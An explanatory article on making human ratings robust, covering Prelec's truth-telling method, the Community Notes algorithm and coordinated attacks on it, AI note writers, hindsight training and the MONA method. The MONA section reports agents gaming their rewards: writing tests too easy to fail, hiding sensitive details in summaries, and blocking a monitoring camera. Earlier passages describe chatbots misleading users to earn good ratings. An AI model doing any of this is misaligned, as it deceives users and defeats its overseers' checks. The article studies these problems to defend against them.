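Honesty is rewarded because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds the advice unsound will expect that view to be more common than someone who finds the advice sound would. Each person should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common that person's view is. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people start from the same beliefs and update them in the same way.

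John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried the method on more than 2,000 psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling*. They told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. However, the participants may have responded to being told that honesty would affect the donation rather than to the scoring rule itself.

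The same idea can pick out correct answers. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know better expect to be outnumbered, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted even when it loses the vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* that choosing these "surprisingly popular" answers produced about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

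Neither use removes a bias that everyone shares and expects. If 70% of people prefer a flattering reply and the group predicts 70%, both answers score zero. Organised raters can also make an answer look surprisingly popular by predicting very low support for it, because Prelec's rule averages predictions with a geometric mean, which is sensitive to very low values. If 90 people predict 15% for an answer and ten conspirators predict 0.1%, the average drops to about 9%. The conspirators do badly on the second score, but that might not deter a political campaign.

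### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, is the largest working test of another approach. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

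$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i_u* is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- *f_u* and *f_n* place the rater and the note on a line that the algorithm infers from past ratings. Their product is positive when both are on the same side. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that a rater's position closely tracks political ideology.
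- *i_n* is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain, and it decides whether the note appears.

The algorithm chooses values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each term. The penalty is five times as heavy on *i_n* as on *f_n*, so the algorithm attributes a rating to shared viewpoint where it can. A note appears only if its *i_n* is at least 0.40, its *f_n* is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

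The table shows roughly what this does to three notes with very many ratings. It assumes that raters are at +1 or −1 on the line and would rate an average note 0.5.

| Ratings received | Helpfulness *i_n* | Viewpoint *f_n* |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful from both sides | 0.50 | 0 |
| Helpful from one side, not helpful from the other | 0 | 0.50 |
| Helpful from one side, no ratings from the other | 0.08 | 0.42 |

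Only the first note appears. The third received only praise, but the algorithm attributes most of that praise to a shared viewpoint, so a large number of votes from one side has little effect.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter compared this rule with a supermajority vote that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, notes chosen by supermajority made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by the new rule made them 41% less likely. The researchers also used this survey to select the new rule, so the result could exaggerate the rule's advantage. In a later survey with a lower threshold for including notes, the effect was 26%.

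People on both sides can agree on something false, so accuracy needs a separate check. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Vaccine claims have authoritative sources, and notes on political disputes may not be as accurate.

### Few notes, and late ones

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that between January 2021 and January 2025, X published only 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. Most posts have had their peak audience by then.

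The penalty on *i_n* explains part of the shortage. Laprevotte shows that it works like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's *k* ratings exceed the prediction from the other terms by an average of *r̄*, then

$$i_n\approx \bar r\times\frac{k}{k+9}$$

A note with an average of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach the required 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only this requirement, and found that a third would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality. Many never will, since 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

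The same correction can make a favourable rating lower a note's score. Suppose the note with 36 ratings, which scores just over 0.400, receives one more rating only 0.1 above the prediction. Its score falls to about 0.394, and it no longer qualifies.

### Coordinated ratings on Community Notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Attackers marked down helpful notes from one side and otherwise rated honestly. When they made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note they targeted, while the other side's notes were largely unaffected. Attackers could suppress nine-tenths of their targets when they made up 5–19% of raters, depending on how polarised the raters were and whose notes the raters chose to rate.

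X removes raters who often disagree with the algorithm's verdicts. In the simulation, this filter failed once there were enough attackers to change those verdicts. With only honest raters and no polarisation, 30–40% of helpful notes still went unpublished.

A group much smaller than 5% of the 1.15 million raters in X's data, which would be about 58,000 accounts, can concentrate on particular notes because many notes have only a few dozen ratings. In Laprevotte's tests on X's real data, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Promoting notes was harder, and five accounts succeeded with 4.0% of their targets.

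Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures of support, opposition and the mix of raters, and the note must still qualify after one more hostile rating. Adding this rule to X's current system would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. Randomly selected raters found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published. The addition made notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. One account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts could promote 17.7%.

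Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, keep the equation but multiply *i_n* by a number that reflects how well each rater's past ratings track the estimated quality of notes. On 45 million real ratings, the method matched the current algorithm's accuracy on popular notes with 26–40% fewer ratings, and simulated attacks moved the scores less. Accuracy means closeness to an estimate based on many more ratings, because nobody knows the notes' true quality. The method still estimates each rater's reliability from the crowd's ratings, so it doesn't protect against a bias that most raters on both sides share.

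### AI writers trained on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed a training signal based on ratings that reward agreement between users who usually disagree. It suggested training a reward model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, then using that model to train an AI note writer.

X has since trained a version of the Grok model on Community Notes data to write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this Community Writer but doesn't give the exact reward used to train it. A second trained model rejects drafts that are unlikely to earn "helpful" status. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful enough to appear, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

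Miller and colleagues, who built the system, measured how often and how quickly its notes won approval, but did not independently check whether the notes were accurate. That check is the most needed measurement, because a writer trained for approval could learn to please both sides with a neutral tone and respectable-looking links without making its claims more reliable. The 98% figure for vaccine notes predates these writers, so it doesn't show whether their notes are accurate.

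Li and Bakker built a different AI writer from prompts and search tools and tested it on live posts from November 2025 to January 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.1 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters also described them as less biased and better sourced. A smaller share of the AI notes appeared (13%, against 18% of human notes), partly because they arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

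The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it could give a few early raters the kind of outsized influence that Muchnik and colleagues found on a news site. Raters now also help write notes. In X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

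### Rating advice after its consequences are known

A user who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Suppose a product is worth 5 points to a shopper if it fits and −3 if it doesn't, and the chance that it fits is 30%. Buying it is worth −0.6 on average, so honest advice would be not to buy it. If the chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, buying it seems worth 4.2 and the chatbot gets a good rating. Ratings given after delivery would, on average, reflect the −0.6.

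In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train models on ratings that evaluators give after seeing what happens following a conversation. Instead of waiting for real outcomes, they show evaluators simulated ones. They prove that this weakens the AI's incentive to mislead, even if the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world.

Researchers tested training with hindsight on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, mostly with AI models standing in for users. Users liked the models trained on immediate feedback, but those models served them poorly. Models trained with hindsight were better at helping users reach their goals, and an evaluation with people supported this result. They also did better on general tests of truthfulness.

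Hindsight helps only when raters learn about the consequences. Users may still rate a chatbot well after it has talked them out of a booking, and a simulator can also leave out what they were never told. Hindsight also fails when the advice changes the person's standards. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob is converted to conspiracy theories and would rate the system higher afterwards than before.

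### Letting users signal what they want

A person can also know immediately that a feed is serving them badly and still keep watching. In Shirali's model, such users can steer the feed only if they look far enough ahead, and a formula gives the distance. Let the valuable video give the user a reward of *r_b* and the tempting one a smaller reward of *r_a*. In the hard case, where other users' habits favour the tempting video, the user has to care about more than this many future recommendations:

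$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

The answer is 5 if the rewards are 10 and 8, but 20 if they are 10 and 9.5, because refusing the tempting video gives up nearly as much reward as the better recommendations will gain.

Now add a button that signals disinterest at a small cost *c*. If the tempting video holds the user for *q* times as long as the valuable one, the requirement falls to

$$\frac{r_b-(r_a/q-c)}{r_b-r_a}$$

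If the rewards are 10 and 8, the tempting video lasts twice as long, and pressing the button costs 1, the user needs to look 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5. The button helps because the user can object to a video without always giving it up. It would not help if pressing it cost 4 or more.

This result is theoretical, and no experiment supports it. It assumes that the algorithm already understands users' strategies and what pressing the button means. A real company would also have to act on the signal even when doing so reduced viewing time. Buttons that take little effort to press are best for the users in this model, but an organised group that wants to bury someone else's posts can also press them easily.

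### Removing the reward for influencing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from causal diagrams like those used to locate incentives to tamper. Designers mark part of the world, such as users' opinions, as "delicate", then train the system only on effects of its actions that do not pass through that part. One way is to calculate the reward as if opinions had developed as they would under some harmless default behaviour.

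In the example of the town choosing between projects A and B, the default could be not to campaign. The system then loses a point if it campaigns, whichever project residents would have favoured otherwise. If a newspaper report would have persuaded them to favour A anyway, the system can do A and earn the full 10 points. Unlike a poll taken at the start, this objective allows for changes of mind that the system didn't cause.

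The method removes the incentive to change people's opinions, but the system may still change them by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore require that opinions be robust to unintended influence, which is doubtful for the audience of a news feed. Developers also need a good model of what people would have thought without the system, which they can never observe directly. The method can also greatly reduce performance when a product is meant to influence people, as a tutor is.

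*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, limits planning instead of marking particular effects as off limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every later reward. MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+\text{approval}_t$$

Here γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The overseer looks ahead and judges how useful the action seems, without waiting to see its results. The system therefore has no reason to begin a trick that would raise its reward later unless the overseer approves of the first step.

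The researchers compared the two methods in three settings:

- *Programming.* A language model wrote tests and then a program, and earned a reward when the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA did not.
- *Loan applications.* A model summarised each application without sensitive details such as nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The rewards came from biased decisions. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the sensitive details in the summary, while with MONA it did not.
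- *Moving boxes.* An agent on a grid earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after one. The ordinary agent blocked the camera's view and carried on. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

As intended, MONA gave up the extra reward that came from cheating, but it can also give up good plans. For example, if a first step would lead to a gain of 10 but the overseer expects only 2, the system will choose a step the overseer values at 3 instead. This matters most for systems that can predict consequences further ahead than their overseers can.

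The protection does not stop tricks that are rewarded immediately. A needless "bye" still gets a heart, and a flattering reply can still win approval from the person who reads it. The protection also weakens if overseers base their approval on how earlier actions turned out, or if a company keeps whichever version does best in a long A/B test. Both again link an action to its later rewards, much like the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

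### What the protections cost

The main drawback of waiting for real consequences is delay. Meta's reward models went out of date within months, so feedback that takes half a year to arrive may be about a chatbot that nobody uses any more. Simulated consequences are available immediately, but developers have to trust that the simulator is accurate.

Stricter standards for raters reduce the amount of data. The early Community Notes algorithm required at least ten ratings from each person, which left 3,261 of 7,544 raters, and further filters removed roughly half of those. Some of the excluded raters were presumably careless or hostile, but others were new. Prelec's method keeps everyone but asks each person an extra question, which would be a large burden for someone who only wants to like a post.

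Protections against organised minorities can also suppress the views of ordinary ones. A rule that requires agreement across groups could hide information about student grants that well-off users would rather not read. Prelec's method can reward a minority view for being more common than people expected, but organised groups can exploit this. Developers have to decide whether it is worse to ignore a real minority or to be fooled by a fake one.

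Someone also has to choose the trusted reference, whether it is a safety rule, an overseer or a baseline for measuring influence. This is fairly easy for lava in a grid world or a historical date, but much harder for marriage advice. If the reference cases were published, outsiders could challenge them, but dishonest raters would also learn which questions they need to answer truthfully.
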